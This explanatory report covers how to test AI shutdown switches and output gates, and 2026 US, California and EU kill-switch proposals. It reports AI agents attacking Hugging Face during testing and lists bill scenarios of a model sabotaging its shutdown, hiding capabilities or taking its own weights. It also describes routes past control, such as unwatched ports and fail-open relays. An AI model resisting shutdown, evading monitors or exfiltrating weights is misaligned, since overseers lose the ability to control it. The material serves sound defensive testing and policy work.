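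The order matters because later results depend on earlier ones. If the list of exits is incomplete, for example, a tester may record a successful block while the data leaves through a port that nobody is watching. All the tests use harmless text.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the list of exits | Every exit on the list has a gate or is closed | That the list is complete |
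| 2. Inject faults | The gate closes after each fault the testers tried | Its response to other faults, or to several at once |
| 3. Cut the gate's power and links | Losing power or contact blocks output | What a gate does when it has power but is stuck |
| 4. Time the stop | How long output continues after a verdict | How long the verdict takes, and whether it is right |
| 5. Drill a full shutdown and recovery | The staff and machines could do it that day | That they could do it without warning, or against a system that resists |
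| 6. Repeat at set intervals | The machines tested still work | The state of the other machines, and of all of them between tests |
| 7. Have outsiders do it | People with no stake in the result found no way through | That there is no way through |

**Exits.** The testers trace every cable, list every device on the host's PCIe connections, and compare both with the builder's inventory and the repair records. They put a *canary*, a random string that appears nowhere else, into the model's output and the accelerator's memory. They then try to send it out by every route, including the storage system and the management controller's own network port, while a receiver at the end of each route checks for it.

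That search misses an encrypted copy, so the testers should also compare the amount of output the gate approved with the amount that left. Suppose the gate's log shows 4.0 megabytes a second of approved output, but the network switch outside the gate counts 4.3, after allowing for packet headers. Something is sending 300 kilobytes a second without approval. It may only be a monitoring program, but at that rate a one-terabyte model could be copied out in about 39 days.

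Testers first cause ordinary faults by crashing or hanging the checker, filling the disk that stores the log, letting a certificate expire, or sending a rule the gate can't read. Then they imitate an intruder by changing one character of a message after approval, reusing an old approval, or redirecting an approved message. Each time, they check what reached the receiver as well as the gate's status light, because a broken gate may also show the wrong status.

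If the gate closes after all of $N$ randomly chosen faults, the testers can estimate how many others might still open it. With 95% confidence, the share $p$ of such faults that open the gate is no higher than the solution of

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If none of 300 test faults opens the gate, up to 1% of faults could still open it. If none of 3,000 does, up to 0.1% could. These estimates hold only for faults that occur at random. An intruder will look for the one that opens the gate, which is why Anderson thought failed break-in attempts proved so little.

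The testers cut the gate's power, its link to the checker and its link to the console, one at a time. They should also lower the voltage slowly, drop half the packets, and break a link in only one direction, because a device that handles a complete failure may behave oddly in a partial one. When the power returns, the gate should stay closed until it has current rules, and it should recheck anything it was holding.

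Standard equipment can fail this test by design. Some network cards for firewalls contain a relay that connects the two sides when the power fails, so that a firewall without power doesn't cut off the office. A gate built on such a card lets output through when it is unplugged.

The timing test for kill switches, and for alarms that interrupt a stream, measures how long output keeps leaving after a "block" verdict. The model's server sends numbered packets at a steady rate, and a recorder beyond the outermost exit notes the last number to arrive after the verdict. The longest time under full load matters more than the average. Even if the gate closes instantly, 10 megabytes already waiting in network cards and switches take 10 milliseconds to drain over a link that carries 1 gigabyte a second. By contrast, a gate that holds output until it passes inspection should let out no part of a refused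 answer.

To test shutdown and recovery, the operator picks one site, warns its customers and the grid company, and runs the whole sequence from the ban in the scheduler to the last confirmation. Staff record which machines didn't respond, whether a copy started elsewhere, how much work the stop destroyed and how long the restart took. They should also rehearse narrower stops, such as one customer or one group of accounts. Recovery time matters because people will hesitate to use a switch if they expect the restart to take two days.

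A drill is easy if the model server carries out every order. Testers can make it harder by running a program that has administrator rights on the host, discards stop orders and tries to restart the model. But this tests only the kinds of resistance they have thought of. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the firmware, drivers or network, and otherwise at intervals based on the fault rates and formulas given earlier. Unplugging the gates on all 12,500 servers every month is impractical, but testing a random sample of 125 is feasible. If all 125 pass, up to 2.4% of the fleet, or about 300 servers, could still have a faulty gate, according to the formula above. Testing every server at this rate would take more than eight years, so most routine testing has to rely on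 the daily dummy message.

Outside testers should get the design documents, a machine to take apart and administrator rights on the host, because a real intruder may have all three. Who pays the testers also matters. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the work continues, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. One remedy is to have a regulator assign the auditor.

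### Time to detect and time to stop

The timing test starts when the gate receives a verdict, but in an emergency the clock starts when the harm does. The total is

$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}$$

and the last term is often by far the smallest.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Even a switch that acted within a millisecond would have made no difference until somebody knew to use it. Cutting the stopping time from one second to a millisecond would have saved less than a second out of nine days.

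An output gate avoids this delay for anything its checker recognises. For everything else, the operator needs to find out quickly when its own machines are responsible. If staff had a victim's network addresses, they could search for them among the destinations in the gate's log in minutes, but they would find nothing if the traffic had gone through another company's computers or an exit without a gate.

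Operators can test detection separately. An outsider sends a harmless but unusual pattern of requests from inside the system to a computer standing in for the victim, then phones the operator's public contact to complain. The operator measures how long it takes to find the machine and the model behind the traffic. A quick trace shows that the complaint reached the right people and that the records were usable. It does not show whether anyone would have noticed the traffic without the call.

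### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

A month before the Hugging Face attack, a US government order led to the shutdown of two leading models without any special hardware. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an action that PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates to 12 June. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them.

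The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic made the models available again.

Revoking access stopped use, but it was too coarse to separate the users the order covered from those it didn't. A hardware gate would have had the same problem. It can enforce a list of permitted accounts, but someone must first establish each user's nationality, which takes time and requires collecting more personal data. Revoking access can also stop dangerous customers, but it does little about an agent working inside the company's own systems, because the model can keep running after the last customer has lost access.

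### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would make such shutdowns a legal duty. The sponsor's copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which became H.R. 9917, covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The duties would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Under these definitions, a company that has not yet released its first powerful model would have no duties. The government would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

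The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the rules, also within 90 days. They would require each company to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), lists throttling as a required ability. The bill itself lists it among the graduated measures the agency must consider when writing the rules. These also include disabling a single capability and moving users to a backup system or an earlier version.

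The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
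- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not cover the incident its sponsors cite to justify it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which hardly describes an attack on another company's computers, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", so whether the breach is exempt is open to argument.

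The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill gives the government neither direct access to servers nor a universal switch. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance by audit or inspection.

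Fines could reach $2 million a day for violating the act and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. The higher fine is about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is about 15% of daily revenue, which the company might be able to pay for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

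The bill would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If that rule had applied in July, counting from the day OpenAI identified its agents, the report would have been due on 4 August. (OpenAI disclosed the matter publicly on 21 July.)

The legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on the bill, but it shows that cosponsors from both parties had joined by 5 October. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it.

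### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, and that Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

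The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would apply earlier, while a model is still in development. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced in July, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary on 19 November of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but no revised text had followed by 26 November.

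Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a federal department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. The bill would also halt development of models trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations until the department had staff and rules. The House and Senate versions, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

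### California: a veto, an order and a new plan

California's legislature had passed a shutdown requirement two years earlier in SB 1047, the 2024 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before starting to train a covered model, developers would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

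In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order convened experts to explore how companies and the state could ensure that dangerous models can be shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It did not give the state a kill switch. The order also told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

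Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under them, state officials could order a model halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, but developers could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

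The plan comes closer than the AI Kill Switch Act to requiring the tests described above. Companies would work with their cloud providers to prepare shutdown procedures for training runs, autonomous agents and user access. Independent specialists would regularly test the procedures and check whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language newspaper report. Lieu's bill provides for an inspection after an emergency order but doesn't require a drill beforehand.

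These recommendations have no legal force, and California has no such shutdown power. Legislators can propose bills to create one once they return to the state capital on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them on it.

### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

Of these jurisdictions, only the European Union has enacted a stop requirement, and it does not yet apply. Article 14 of the AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Where appropriate and proportionate, providers must design these systems so that a human overseer can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A general-purpose chatbot is not covered merely because it is powerful.

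The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

### None of them requires hardware

None of these measures requires a hardware gate or a switch inside a chip, based on their published texts or on descriptions by their sponsors and the press. The Chip Security Act does call for a mechanism in exported chips, but its purpose is to verify their location. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for a "technical capability", and a company could probably provide all four required abilities with ordinary administrative software, much as Anthropic withdrew its models in June.

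A software switch may be enough for a company that still controls its servers. But the bill's list of emergencies includes a system that sabotages its own shutdown, and an intruder or model that controls the host could disable a switch that runs on it. A rule that the switch must work even when the host's software is compromised would cover that case without prescribing a device. CISA could include this rule in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires it to publish within 180 days.

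### Objections, and the sponsors' replies

Critics argue that a mandatory switch would make people feel safer than they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. He also doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. Newsom similarly argued in his 2024 veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

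Supporters answer that no minimum standard exists now. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that developers with reliable controls will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. Both assume that the switch works. A minimum standard with regular outside tests would address much of Thierer's objection, but the bill currently requires only that companies maintain the ability to shut down their models.

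The power could also be misused. Thierer thinks the measure is more likely to be "used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. Lieu replies that the government needs a clear authority and process. His office points to June, when officials "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. That case partly supports him, because it shows that the government can already cause a shutdown without the safeguards in his bill, such as a report to Congress on each order.

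But the bill's safeguards are fairly weak. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The bill also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. Kennedy's bill avoids government misuse by leaving the switch with the companies, but they may be reluctant to stop a profitable product.

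Shutting down a model also disrupts everyone who depends on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu and Moran answer with the graduated response, which could begin by slowing the model down and moving users to a backup. The bill would require the agency to consider these steps and the risk to critical infrastructure, but not to adopt the steps. It also doesn't require hospitals or other users to have a fallback ready, so an order judged proportionate could still leave a pharmacy without its prescription checks.
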